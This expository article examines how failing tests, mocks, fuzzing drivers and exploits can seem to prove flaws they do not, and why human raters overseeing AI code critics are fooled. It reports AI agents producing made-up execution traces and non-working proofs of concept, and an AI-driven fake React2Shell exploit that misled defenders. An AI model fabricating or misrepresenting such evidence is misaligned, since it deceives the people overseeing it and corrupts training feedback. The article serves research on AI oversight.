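# Misleading executable evidence: when a failing test or exploit does not show the flaw it seems to show, and why raters believe it

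## What a failing test is supposed to prove

Misleading executable evidence is a test, script or exploit that runs exactly as its author describes but does not show the flaw its author claims. Software engineers have long encountered it in bug reports and test suites. It also matters for overseeing AI systems, because people now use one AI system to help judge the work of another. A person deciding whether a long program is correct may get a list of supposed flaws from a second model, the critic. The critic can attach an artifact to each claim, meaning anything executable, such as a failing test, a script that computes a counterexample, an exploit, or an input that crashes the program. The rater, the person who decides whether the flaw is real, can then run the artifact as well as read the claim.

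The rater's verdict often affects more than the one program. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training AI assistants, developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly. If raters believe in flaws that do not exist, the training penalises good work.

### From written critiques to running code

The first critics of this kind wrote their critiques in prose. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries of short texts. Labellers who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than labellers working alone. When people had written deliberately misleading summaries, labellers who saw the critiques found the intended flaw 50% more often.

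The method depends on the assumption, stated in the paper, that judging the help is easier than judging the work. The paper's example is that "verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs". Saunders and colleagues also ran experiments on artificial tasks that they chose partly because the assumption holds there. In one of them, a model assigns true or false to the variables of a logical formula, and a critique names a single clause that the assignment leaves unsatisfied. Anyone can check the critique by reading that clause, but claims about real software are seldom so easy to check.

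Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) applied the method to code. Its critic, CriticGPT, was a model of the GPT-4 family that read a programming question and an answer and attached comments to quoted lines of the answer. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than contractors whom OpenAI paid for code review. The models also reported bugs that did not exist. CriticGPT invented fewer than ChatGPT, and a contractor working with CriticGPT passed on fewer than CriticGPT alone, but people working unaided invented far fewer still. McAleese and colleagues called the absolute rate of nitpicks and hallucinated bugs "still quite high" and warned that hallucinated bugs could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Training could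 not simply remove the problem, because critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more spurious ones.

For most of the training data, the contractors knew of a real bug because they had planted it in the code themselves before rating the critiques. McAleese and colleagues chose this design partly because contractors may struggle to validate a free-form critique that makes obscure claims. The contractors did agree with each other less on code without a planted bug. A rater in ordinary use has no planted bug to check a critique against.

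OpenAI's later reviewers can run code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe CriticGPT as a design for simpler tasks that was unsuitable for deployment. They gave a GPT-5 reviewer access to the whole repository and the ability to execute code, and it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. (The comparison changed both things together, so it leaves open how much execution contributed.) They also wrote down when a finding is worth showing to a developer. The reviewer should maximise

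$$pS - V - (1 - p)F$$

where $p$ is the probability that the finding is correct, $S$ is the cost that a correct finding saves, $V$ is the cost of having a person check it, and $F$ is the damage that a false alarm does. The middle term can be large. Trębacz, in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk with the same title, recalled taking a comment on her own code to be wrong and needing an hour of digging to discover that the model was right.

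An executable artifact could shrink that middle term, because rerunning a test may take seconds. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AnyPoC* that a bug report in prose is a hypothesis somebody must check by hand, so the critic should supply a proof of concept, an executable artifact that triggers the bug. Commercial tools already work this way. OpenAI's March 2026 announcement, *Codex Security now in research preview*, describes an agent that looks for vulnerabilities and can, with a suitable setup, build working proofs of concept, "giving security teams stronger evidence". Whether this evidence is stronger depends on whether rerunning the test settles the question that took Trębacz an hour to answer.

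### The parts of a test

A software test runs code on chosen inputs and compares the result with what it should be. The comparison is usually an assertion, a line of code stating that some condition holds, and the test fails if it doesn't. The first example in *Get Started*, the introduction to the widely used Python testing tool pytest, has a function that adds one to its input and a test asserting that the function returns 5 when given 3. Pytest prints "assert 4 == 5" and then "1 failed". The output would be the same whether the mistake was in the function, which should add two, or in the test, which should expect 4.

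The official vocabulary is just as neutral about where the fault lies. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board's *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* defines a failed test as one whose actual result does not match its expected result. It has a separate verdict, "error", for cases where it is unclear whether the problem lies in the thing being tested. A result that reports a nonexistent defect is called a "false-positive" or "false-fail" result. "False alarm" is less ambiguous, because some studies use "false positive" for the opposite mistake, in which a rater accepts wrong work.

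The part of a test that decides what counts as correct behaviour is the oracle. Often it is a single expected value, like the 5 above. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey from 2015, treat an oracle as a function $D$ that takes a record $a$ of what the tester did and what the system did in response, and returns true if the behaviour is acceptable. Beside it they put an ideal oracle $G$, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer. An oracle is complete if

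$$G(a) \Rightarrow D(a),$$

that is, if it accepts all behaviour that really is acceptable. A test with a wrong expected value breaks this rule: $G(a)$ is true, $D(a)$ is false, and the screen shows a failure. Barr and colleagues add that nobody can know $G$ except in trivial cases.

In practice, the specification stands in for $G$ by describing what the code should do. ISTQB defines a specification as a document, but Barr and colleagues observe that practitioners often don't write one. The last source of information about correct behaviour is then a person who knows the informal expectations. For an AI critique, that person may have to be the rater.

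A run also depends on its environment, which is everything other than the code under review, including libraries, settings, files, services and hardware. Barr and colleagues count configuration, platform settings and database contents among the stimuli of a test, alongside the inputs that the tester deliberately chooses. On that view, running the same inputs on a differently configured machine is a different test. Testers sometimes change the environment on purpose by using a mock, a stand-in that replaces a real component while a test runs, such as a pretend payment service that approves every card. Python's standard library includes *unittest.mock*, which lets whoever writes the test replace parts of the program and choose the values that the replacements return. Whoever writes an artifact therefore controls part of the environment in which the code runs.

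### Five claims behind one failure

A rater who takes a failing test as proof of a flaw accepts five claims, usually without spelling them out:

1. The output comes from a real run.
2. The run reached the code under review.
3. That code caused the failure.
4. The expected value is what the specification requires.
5. The conditions of the test can arise in real use.

The argument needs all of them. Four solid claims and one false one leave the flaw unproven.

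The first claim needs checking because a language model can write plausible output for a program it never ran. Zhao and colleagues report that ordinary AI agents, when asked to prove a bug report, lean towards "success" and may produce proofs of concept that do not work or made-up execution traces. Their system checks the facts in the report before attempting a proof and has a separate agent rerun the artifact afterwards. It rejected 9.7 times as many false reports as the coding agents they compared it with. Raters can settle the first claim by rerunning the test themselves. The same rerun can settle the second if they check where execution stopped as well as the verdict on the last line.

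Execution alone does not show what caused a failure. To learn that, the rater has to compare the run with another that differs in one thing, or trace how the program reached the failing line. In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026), for example, a language model writes test programs that print "BUG FOUND" when their oracle is triggered. The message means only that the oracle's condition came true. The model may have written an inaccurate oracle, or an unintended side effect may have triggered it.

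The specification determines the expected value. Rerunning the test can't show whether that value is right, because a test with a wrong expected value fails every time, which can make it look more reliable. A failure may also never occur in real use. Suppose a critic passes an empty value to a function and the function crashes. If every caller in the program filters out empty values first, users will never see that crash. Some teams would still want the function hardened and others would not, so whether the crash is a flaw also depends on what people want from the code. Zhao and colleagues require a valid proof of concept to exercise the system through realistic usage. They also assume that if a valid proof of concept exists, the bug report is true, although a true report may lack one. That assumption is reasonable, but mostly because calling a proof of concept valid already means accepting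 much the same five claims.

Likewise, a passing test may not show that a flaw has been fixed. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, describe an agent repairing a date-formatting routine that mishandles locales. The agent edits the routine, writes a test that the output is a string, and sees it pass. The test would have passed before the edit too. Xu and Wu replayed such checks on the original buggy code and on the developers' own fix, and found that 46.0% of 2,548 passing checks could not distinguish the buggy code from the repaired code. This figure covers agents checking their own repairs, so it does not estimate how often a critic's failing test misleads. But it does show that real but irrelevant runs are common when AI agents choose what to test.

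### Four failing tests for one function

Suppose the function `days_between(start, end)` is specified to count the start day but not the end day, as a hotel counts nights. It looks up the length of each month in a calendar module, but it uses the table for ordinary years and has no rule for leap years, so it has a real flaw. A critic who claims that the function miscounts days attaches one of the following tests, each of which prints "1 failed".

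| Test | What it runs | Expected | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tries to import a package that is not installed, before calling the function | – | – |
| B | 1 January to 1 February 2026, with a stand-in calendar module that gives January 30 days | 31 | 30 |
| C | 1 March to 3 March 2026 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 28 February to 1 March 2028 | 2 | 1 |

The second claim is false for Test A, because the run stops before it reaches `days_between`. If the import had been at the top of the file instead of inside the test, pytest would have reported an error rather than a failure, which would at least have been a hint. The third claim is false for Test B. The function ran and the expected value is right, but the wrong length for January came from the stand-in. The fourth claim is false for Test C, because the specification gives 2 and the critic also counted the end day. Only Test D shows a flaw. Because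 2028 is a leap year, the days to count are 28 and 29 February, and the function misses 29 February.

A rater who sees only the last line of output cannot tell D from the other tests. A rater who reads the rest can identify Test A, but B, C and D each report a mismatch of one between two numbers.

Researchers who study generated tests require more than a failure. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) states that a test that reproduces a bug must fail on the buggy version and pass after the fix. Such a test is usually called fail-to-pass. Test D qualifies because it passes once someone adds a leap-year rule to `days_between`. Tests A, B and C still fail after that change, because A lacks its package, B has a faulty calendar and C expects the wrong number.

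Benchmarks can apply this standard because they include a fix that the project's developers wrote. A rater judging a new critique usually has no such fix unless the critic supplies one, and a critic that has misread the specification may well change the code to match its misreading. If it changes `days_between` to count the end day, every result goes up by one. Tests B, C and D now all pass, but the function is wrong for every pair of dates without a 29 February between them.

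## Tests that fail for an unrelated reason

A failing test is irrelevant to a critic's claim if it would still fail in the same way after removing only the claimed flaw from the code. A relevant test would pass after that change. If the critic has invented the flaw, there is nothing to remove, so every failing test it attaches is irrelevant. Broken mocks and wrong expected values can produce such failures, but many have more ordinary causes, such as a missing file or a misused library.

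Kang, Yoon and Yoo (2022), in *Large Language Models are Few-shot Testers*, gave an early measure of how often failing tests don't reproduce the reported bug. Their tool, LIBRO, used OpenAI's Codex model to write 50 tests for each of 750 bug reports from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects with the developers' fixes. For 570 of the bugs, at least one test compiled and failed on the buggy code, but for only 251 did such a test also pass on the fixed code. For the other 319, a developer would have had failing tests but no reproduction of the bug.

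An irrelevant failure doesn't show that the claim is false, either. One LIBRO test for Checkstyle, which checks the style of Java code, failed because it tried to open a file that did not exist. When Kang and colleagues created the file and pasted in the code from the bug report, the same test reproduced the bug.

In ordinary use, LIBRO has no fixed version of the code to check against, so it looks for tests that fail in the same way. It groups failing tests by error type and message, and shows a developer results only if at least two tests match. This left 350 bugs, of which LIBRO had actually reproduced 219, or 63%. Requiring more than ten matching failures raised that figure to 84% but kept only 42% of the bugs that LIBRO could reproduce. Matching failures are useful evidence, but all 50 tests come from one model, so if it habitually misuses a library, its tests will fail alike for that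 reason too.

### Broken setups, misused libraries and mismatched formats

Filippelli and colleagues give the most detailed taxonomy of what goes wrong. They studied two tools that write tests from bug reports: OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent, and AssertFlip, a specialised test writer (Khatib, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025). They ran each tool with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini on bug reports from SWT-Bench Verified, a benchmark built from open-source Python projects and their developers' fixes. The four combinations produced 994 tests, of which 435 did not reproduce the reported bug, and the researchers labelled each of these by hand.

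They classed 258 as mechanical failures. In 120 of these, a problem with the environment stopped the run before the test began. One test for the astronomy library astropy never started because pytest did not recognise a command-line option. Another 101 called a library incorrectly. For example, a report about the web framework Django described a crash while loading data into a table whose name is also a database keyword. The generated test also crashed, but only because it had never created the table. A rater who read about a crash in the report and then saw the test crash could easily think the test had reproduced the reported bug.

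In 26 cases the test compared output in the wrong format. One of these tests, for the data library xarray, failed because its assertion listed two names in the opposite order from the output. The remaining mechanical failures were four cases with a wrong file path and seven in which the tool delivered no test.

Another 158 tests ran but were badly built. Of these, 65 performed steps unrelated to what triggers the bug, 58 checked the wrong thing, and 35 supplied unsuitable inputs or mocks. Only 19 of the 435 came from misunderstanding what the bug report required.

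In the taxonomy, a "failing" test is one that fails to reproduce the bug, and all the bugs were real, so these figures are not a false-alarm rate. Nobody showed the tests to raters, who would probably have recognised an unknown command-line option as a setup problem. The counts are better evidence of which mistakes to expect, at least from small models. The combined results for the two tools are as follows.

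| Kind of failure | GPT-4o-mini (267 tests) | GPT-5-mini (727 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 137 (51%) | 121 (17%) |
| Badly built test | 67 (25%) | 91 (13%) |
| Misunderstood requirement | 4 (1.5%) | 15 (2.1%) |
| All | 208 (78%) | 227 (31%) |

The stronger model made far fewer mechanical errors and slightly more misunderstandings, and both differences hold within each tool. Nineteen misunderstandings are too few to rule out chance, but Filippelli and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. On another Django report, GPT-4o-mini's test stopped at a missing module. GPT-5-mini's test got past that point, then failed because it ignored a requirement in the report. Mechanical errors may therefore have hidden some of the weaker model's misunderstandings.

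Cruder errors are easier for a rater to spot. If a module is missing, the error message names it. But a test based on a misunderstood requirement can fail with an ordinary mismatch between two values, and the rater has to know the requirement to see that the test is wrong. If the trend continues with better models, a critic's tests will mislead less often, but the misleading ones will take longer to catch.

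Some of the mechanical errors are hard to fix. Filippelli and colleagues added a sentence of guidance, such as an instruction to study a particular library, to each of 11 reports on which AssertFlip had failed. This fixed all five cases of wrong inputs or assertions but only two of the six cases of library misuse. In the other four, a general reminder could not replace knowledge of the library.

Larger models make many of the same mistakes when they can't run their tests. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the buggy functions from 832 Defects4J bugs, along with tests that exposed each bug. They asked for a repair and for additional tests that would expose the same bug. Only some of the additional tests failed on the buggy code and passed on the developers' fix: 30.5% of Claude's, 34.6% of DeepSeek's and 48.4%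 of GPT-5's. All three models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

Cai and colleagues also examined 185 faulty tests by hand. Of these, 64 did not compile, and 56 passed on both the buggy and the fixed code, so nobody would have taken them as evidence of a bug. Another 51 compiled but failed on the fixed code. Of those, 34 had wrong expectations about output or exceptions, 9 agreed only with the model's own repair, and only 8 crashed for reasons unrelated to the bug. None of the 8 came from GPT-5. A critic that can run code will usually notice and fix a test that doesn't compile, so the faulty tests that reach a rater are likely to come from the other groups.

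Deciding why a test failed can be hard even for experienced programmers. Two of the researchers, each with three to five years of Java experience, independently labelled the faulty tests and other intermediate outputs. Before they discussed the cases, their agreement was only 0.49 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Filippelli and colleagues reached 0.953, but they used different categories, and many of their failures had a cause that was obvious from the failure itself.

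### Failures that come and go

Some tests fail only sometimes. A flaky test gives different results on the same code under the same conditions. Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, use a definition that anyone can apply. Run the test $n$ times and record $r_i = 1$ if run $i$ passes and $r_i = 0$ if it fails, crashes or times out. The test is flaky if

$$0 < \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i < n.$$

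Berndt and colleagues had GPT-4o and a Mistral model extend the test suites of four database systems, then ran each new test 30 times. Flaky tests were rare, with the highest rate, 0.71%, coming from the Mistral model on MySQL. Of the 115 flaky tests, 72 relied on an order that the database doesn't guarantee. One of these merged two rows in DuckDB and required them in a fixed order, although DuckDB may return them in either order. A flaky test with a different problem drew 10,000 random numbers and asserted an exact value for their spread. Kang and colleagues likewise found that fewer than 2% of LIBRO's tests were flaky.

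Even a low rate of flaky failures can add up over many runs. Berndt and colleagues cite a report from Google that flaky failures broke 3.5% of the runs in its continuous-integration pipeline, which tests code changes automatically. A critic makes the problem worse if it writes hundreds of tests and attaches only those that fail, because it will select flaky tests along with informative ones. Models also copy flakiness from the code they read. When Berndt and colleagues added an assertion that randomly failed half the time to existing tests, the models copied it into two-thirds of the new tests for the database SAP HANA and half of those for MySQL.

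Rerunning the test is the obvious remedy, but it works less well the more often the test fails. If each run fails independently with probability $q$, then $k$ reruns all fail with probability $q^k$. A test that fails half the time will fail all five of five reruns about 3% of the time. A test that fails nine times in ten will do so 59% of the time, and a rater who sees five failures will probably conclude that the failure is stable.

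A test can also fail consistently without revealing a bug. GPT-4o added 2,975 tests to SAP HANA that compiled, and 1,678 of them passed. Berndt and colleagues found five flaky ones. It seems unlikely that most of the 1,297 that failed had revealed bugs in a mature commercial database, and rerunning cannot identify a faulty test that fails every time.

### Running the test on fixed code

When a test fails every time, the rater needs a different control, which is to run the same test on code that lacks the flaw, as the fail-to-pass standard requires. This catches most setup errors, because a missing package or a misspelt function name makes the test fail on both versions of the code.

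Some systems check why a test fails before accepting it as evidence of a bug. *AgentBug-Smith* (2026), a system that reproduces bugs in the software around AI agents, accepts a test only if it fails on the buggy version in the way the bug report describes. One danger is that Python may import an installed copy of a package instead of the source code under review, so the rater sees results from the wrong program. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) describes a system that pairs the version of a program that introduced a bug with the version that fixed it. Old and new versions often need different libraries and settings, so more than the code may have changed between the failing run and the passing one. The system therefore also examines the causes of the failures and the code changes before it accepts the pair.

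Even a genuine fail-to-pass result can be weak evidence about a repair. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) describes a bug in the algebra library SymPy that left out the brackets around certain denominators when printing a formula. One generated test checked only that the output differed from the known wrong output, so it passed on both the developers' fix and an incorrect fix that avoided the faulty code by simplifying the formula first. The test did fail because of the bug, so a rater can use it to confirm that the flaw exists, but not to decide whether a fix has removed it.

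The same work includes an experiment in which a coding agent running GPT-5-mini tried to repair bugs with and without a generated test to guide it. Strict fail-to-pass tests raised its success rate by 8.5 percentage points, and lax ones made no difference. Tests that failed even on the developers' fix lowered the rate to 40.9%, from 44.5% with no test. Human raters may react differently.

Often the only fix available is one the critic wrote itself. It is still a useful control for setup errors but a much poorer one for misunderstandings, because the critic may have built the same misreading into both the test and the fix. In *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, an agent that wrote both the test and the fix got both wrong in 19.9% of cases, compared with the 10.6% expected if the two kinds of error were independent. When the fix was wrong, the test was also wrong 51.8% of the time. The nine tests in Cai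 and colleagues' sample that passed only on the model's own patch show the same problem. They failed on both the buggy code and the developers' version.

### Matching the failure to the report

Without a fixed version, the rater or the critic can at least ask whether the failure looks like the one in the claim. Nashid, Pradel and colleagues (2025), in *Issue2Test*, built a system around this question. It uses GPT-4o-mini throughout and works in three phases:

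1. The model reads the bug report, suggests several possible causes, writes down how the project usually organises its tests, and picks out the relevant files.
2. It writes a test for each suspected cause. A linter, a program that looks for mistakes without running the code, checks the result, and the model corrects whatever the linter finds.
3. The system runs the test. The model classifies the outcome as a compilation error, a crash or a failed assertion, and decides whether the reported problem caused it. If so, the system keeps the test. If the test passed or failed for another reason, the model revises it and the system runs it again, for up to 20 rounds.

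If several tests survive, the model ranks them and the system returns the top-ranked one. On 276 bug reports from SWT-Bench Lite, a smaller selection from the same source, Issue2Test produced a fail-to-pass test for 84, or 30.4%. The best earlier system did so for 60.

The remaining errors show how the check in the third phase can go wrong. Issue2Test reproduced none of the 11 issues from Sphinx, a tool that generates documentation. For three of them, the assertion failed both before and after the developers' fix. One of the three was a request to extend an existing setting to a section headed "Other parameters". The test failed, and the model classified this failure as a direct match because the feature was missing. The feature was indeed missing, but the test still failed after the developers added it, so something else must have been wrong with the test.

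Comparing a test's failure message with the claimed flaw is an especially weak check when the same system wrote both. A critic that reports a flaw will write assertions in the vocabulary of that flaw, so the message will fit the claim whether or not the flaw is real. *ReProAgent* (2026) describes a somewhat stricter review, which compares the bug report, the test code and the run's output before accepting a failing test. Including the test code helps because a forgotten setup step may be visible only there, but a language model still makes the judgement.

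### Starting from a test that passes

Khatib and colleagues wanted to depend less on that judgement. They list more than a dozen ways a generated test can fail for reasons unrelated to the bug, including syntax errors, uninitialised variables, calls to nonexistent functions and mismatched library versions. A passing run rules out most of these. Their tool, AssertFlip, therefore first asks the model for a test that treats the buggy behaviour as correct and so passes on the buggy code.

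If a function returns 1 where it should return 2, the first version of the test asserts that the result is 1. If the test breaks, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to ten times. Once the test passes, the model changes the assertion to 2 and alters as little else as possible. The test now fails, and a missing import can't be the reason, because the setup worked before and only the assertion has changed. In effect, the passing version serves as a control run without needing a fixed version of the function.

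AssertFlip then uses a separate prompt to have a model check, from the error output and the bug report, whether the bug caused the failure. If the answer is no, AssertFlip drops its plan and starts again with a different one, up to ten times. If it never finds an acceptable test, it returns none.

With GPT-4o, AssertFlip delivered tests for 326 of the 433 reports in SWT-Bench Verified and reproduced 189 bugs, which is 43.6% of all the reports and 58% of those with a test. Khatib and colleagues also tried a variant that asked for failing tests directly but was otherwise the same. It delivered 330 tests but reproduced only 105 bugs. The later taxonomy by Filippelli and colleagues is consistent with this. They found 5 environment errors among AssertFlip's 334 tests and 115 among the 660 from OpenHands, which, unlike AssertFlip, does not require tests to pass first.

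AssertFlip is good at preventing mechanical failures, yet 137 of its 326 tests still did not reproduce the bug. Inverting the assertion shows that the assertion caused the failure, but not that the new assertion is right. For example, it would have ruled out the `days_between` test with the missing package, but not the one that counted the end day.

The procedure can also produce a clean, stable failure on correct code. A critic that wrongly believes a function is faulty can write a passing test that asserts what the function does, then invert the assertion. Only the final prompt can then reject the test, and Khatib and colleagues acknowledge that this check sometimes accepts bad tests and rejects good ones. The check does help, since without it AssertFlip delivered 352 tests but reproduced only 167 bugs. But all 433 reports describe real bugs, so these numbers don't show how often the check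 would reject a test for a bug that doesn't exist.

Khatib and colleagues suggest measuring coverage, the share of relevant lines that a test executes, as a second filter. When AssertFlip reproduced the bug, its tests covered 78.4% of the lines that the developers later changed, compared with 26.1% when it didn't. A rater doesn't know which lines a future fix will change but can check whether the run reached the lines that the critic blames. Low coverage would be a good reason to doubt the test, but a test for an imaginary flaw can also execute the blamed lines, so high coverage would be less reassuring.

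## Failures produced by mocks and altered environments

A test can run the right code and still mislead because its author changed something around that code. Test B, the `days_between` test with a 30-day January, is an example. The failure is misleading whenever it depends on a condition that can't occur in real use. Unlike a run that stops at a missing package, such a run finishes and gives exactly the result the critic predicted.

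A test that uses a mock can still expose a real fault. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a routine that asks a bank to authorise a payment and may try up to three times if the bank's system times out. The test replaces the bank with a mock that times out once and then approves. A correct routine stops after the approval, having made two calls, but the faulty one makes a third. Both report success, so the test also requires exactly two calls, and it fails on the faulty routine. Testers can't easily make a real bank time out on demand, but real banks do sometimes time out and then approve, and the faulty routine will then make the same unnecessary call.

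Now suppose the mock raises an error that the bank's software never produces, and the routine crashes. The test would look much the same to a rater, but nobody could reproduce the crash with the real software.

The rater can check whether the altered part caused the failure by replacing it with the real component, or with the normal way into the program, and running the test again. If the failure still occurs, the mock did not cause it. If the failure disappears, the mock may have been wrong, or the real component may not have behaved that way during that run, as when a mock bank service times out and the real one happens not to. The rater then has to check documentation, source code or logs to see whether the real component could ever do what the mock did.

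Earlier research cited by Ning and colleagues found that developers introduced 83% of tests with mocks because the real component was hard to set up, unreliable or unavailable. The mocks that a rater most needs to check are therefore often the hardest to remove.

### Mocks written by coding agents

Coding agents seem to use mocks more readily than people do. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined more than 1.2 million commits, or saved changes to a project's code, from 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects in 2025. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added a mock, compared with 26% of the others. Some of the others may contain unlabelled AI-written code, so the difference between agents and people is uncertain. Hora and Robbes detected mocks by searching for names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake",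 which measures how common mocks are but not how many misrepresent the real component.

Ning and colleagues came closer to measuring that. They collected 165 sets of tests for Java and Python code, removed the mocks, and asked language models and coding agents to write them again. They then compared each mock's behaviour with the original, such as which calls it answered and what it returned. Their score combines precision $P$, the share of the generated behaviours that match the original, with recall $R$, the share of the original behaviours that the generated mock reproduces:

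$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

The three agents, all running DeepSeek-v4-pro, sometimes ran out of time. More than 99% of the tests they delivered passed, but the behaviour of their mocks scored an average of only 69% on Java and 49% on Python. With extra time, the agents produced more tests that ran, but their mocks were no more faithful.

These scores probably overstate the number of harmful mocks. A mock that returns a different but equally realistic value counts as a mismatch, and Ning and colleagues hid the real components' code from the agents, which might do better if they could read it. Still, the results show that an agent can revise a test until it passes, as this experiment required, without accurately mocking the components around it. A critic trying to prove a flaw wants the test to fail instead, and may settle on the first mock that makes it fail.

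*MockMaster* (2026) cites surveys in which developers report leaving some behaviours out of their mocks and covering only the simplest or most common cases. A critic that reuses a project's existing mocks can therefore produce a misleading failure without altering anything itself.

### The invalid React2Shell exploits

In December 2025, many security professionals had to judge exploits that worked only in altered environments. On 3 December, the maintainers of React, a widely used library for building websites, released a patch for CVE-2025-55182, or React2Shell. The flaw was in Server Components, a feature that runs part of a page's code on the server, and it let outsiders run their own code on affected servers. It was real and had the maximum severity score of 10. In the roughly 30 hours before a working exploit circulated publicly, people published many that did not work.

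Several of these came with their own example server, which the security company Miggo analyzed. The server loaded a real React file that the patch had changed. It then gave React a fake manifest, the list of functions that browsers may ask a server to run. The fake manifest included a built-in module that can execute any code it receives. The server then called an internal React function with this list and ran whatever came back. An outsider could run code on that server, as the exploit's author had claimed.

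In real applications built with Next.js, a popular framework based on React, by contrast, the build process writes the manifest, which lists the application's own server functions under hard-to-guess identifiers. The server refuses requests for anything else. The exploit failed when Miggo's researchers tried it on ordinary Next.js applications.

The example server was convincing partly because much of it was genuine. A rater who checked whether the run used code changed by the patch would have found that it did. Rerunning the exploit on patched React would have been more revealing. Miggo noticed that the patch would not have closed a route through a built-in module, so the exploit would probably have worked just as well after the fix and therefore depended on something other than React2Shell.

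Davidson (2025), who discovered the React flaw, issued a warning within hours. *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* rejected any exploit that needed a developer to have "explicitly exposed dangerous functionality to the client", because such a server would be unsafe whether or not React had a flaw. Davidson was less worried about unnecessary alarm than about false reassurance, since someone who ran an invalid exploit against a vulnerable server would see it fail and might conclude that the server was safe.

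Some defenders had already relied on the wrong evidence. *Reacting to Shells* (Black, 2025), an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, discusses a widely shared collection of exploit code labelled the "real working POC" (proof of concept). A later version of its description disclosed that the AI model Claude had driven the project. By then, security firms had written detection rules based on the code, and other researchers had copied it. Many defenders were looking for traces of the imitation attack instead of the real one, so some organisations may have wrongly believed they were protected. Black does not say how many firms made this mistake, but the episode shows that professionals under time pressure can accept exploit code before anyone has tried it on a normal installation.

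The invalid exploits also fooled attackers. According to The Record's *Chinese hackers exploiting React2Shell bug impacting countless websites, Amazon researchers say*, Amazon's security staff saw many attackers using exploits that could not work. One attacker made 116 attempts in about an hour. Amazon's CJ Moses took this as a sign that attackers were debugging their methods against live targets, which would have shown them whether the exploits worked on a real system, as tests on the example servers did not.

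The share of working exploits changed quickly. On 4 December, Rapid7 (2025) reported that nobody had verified any of the published exploits. A working one appeared that afternoon, and many people adapted it. *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub* (Baines, 2025) reports that VulnCheck's reviewers had approved 128 exploits from GitHub and blocked 127 by noon on 10 December. Trend Micro's *CVE-2025-55182* reports about 145 exploits, most of which did not trigger the flaw. The two companies may have used different samples and standards. Neither count separates exploits that relied on imitated servers from those that were broken for other reasons, so the number of misleading environments is unknown.

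Even without a fake environment, a simple check can mislead if it overlooks protections in a normal installation. Davidson praised some scanners for reliably finding unpatched Next.js servers, but pointed out that certain hosting providers had added runtime protections. A server could therefore have the vulnerable version of React and still resist the attack. Davidson suspected that many bug reports based on scanner results were false alarms because they didn't account for these protections.

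### Calling a function with impossible input

Fuzzing, which runs software on huge numbers of random or altered inputs and watches for crashes, produces similar false alarms on a larger scale. A complete program can take random files or text directly, but a function inside a library needs a small program, called a driver or harness, to turn random bytes into arguments and call it. The driver determines what the function receives, so it is part of the environment in which the crash occurs.

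Google runs a free fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, for more than 1,300 open-source projects. Its companion system, OSS-Fuzz-Gen, uses language models to write new drivers, especially for functions that existing drivers rarely reach. Many of those functions are deep inside a program and normally receive input that earlier code has checked and organised. A driver that calls them directly skips those steps.

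Amusuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseCrashReducer*, illustrate the problem with `crxDecodePlane`, a function in the image library LibRaw. It works as follows:

1. In normal use, other LibRaw functions first build a structure called `CrxImage`, which records how many tiles the image has and where their data is stored. They then pass its address to `crxDecodePlane`.
2. `crxDecodePlane` assumes that the address leads to a complete `CrxImage`. It reads the number of tiles and follows the stored addresses without checking them.
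3. The generated driver instead creates a block of up to 2,048 random bytes and passes the address of that block.
4. If the block is too small, the function reads past its end and crashes. A larger block doesn't help much, because the function will treat random bytes as addresses and try to read from them.

The resulting report would correctly show an invalid memory access inside `crxDecodePlane` and the calls that led to it. But if every real caller supplies a proper `CrxImage`, no image file can cause this crash. FuzzingBrain, a blog by researchers who audit fuzzing drivers, describes this as the most confusing kind of false alarm, because the mistake is in the driver but the crash appears in the library. A rater who checks only whether the crash occurred in the code under review will wrongly conclude that the library is flawed.

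Amusuo and colleagues ran OSS-Fuzz-Gen on 1,555 functions from 336 projects, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model and ten attempts per function. The unmodified system recorded 5,080 crashes and marked 3,583 (71%) as false alarms. With better instructions for writing drivers, it recorded 4,835 crashes and marked 70% as false alarms. The system's own AI agents, not the projects' developers, assigned these labels, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

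Other studies also found that drivers caused crashes, although their figures vary widely with the method. In *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025), 5% to 10% of AI-written drivers crashed during an hour of fuzzing. People examined the crashes by hand and attributed them to the drivers rather than to the functions under test.

A faulty driver can hide a real flaw as well as produce a false one. FuzzingBrain describes a driver for the encryption library OpenSSL that called functions in the wrong order and so never ran the encryption code it was supposed to test. Within seconds of the researchers correcting the order, the fuzzer found a memory error that had been in the code for more than 25 years.

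### Preventing and filtering false crashes

FalseCrashReducer adds two steps to OSS-Fuzz-Gen, one before it writes a driver and one after a crash. In the first step, an AI agent reads the target function and its callers and lists what the function needs. For `crxDecodePlane`, the list includes a valid `CrxImage` and a call to a particular setup function. The driver-writing agent then receives this list.

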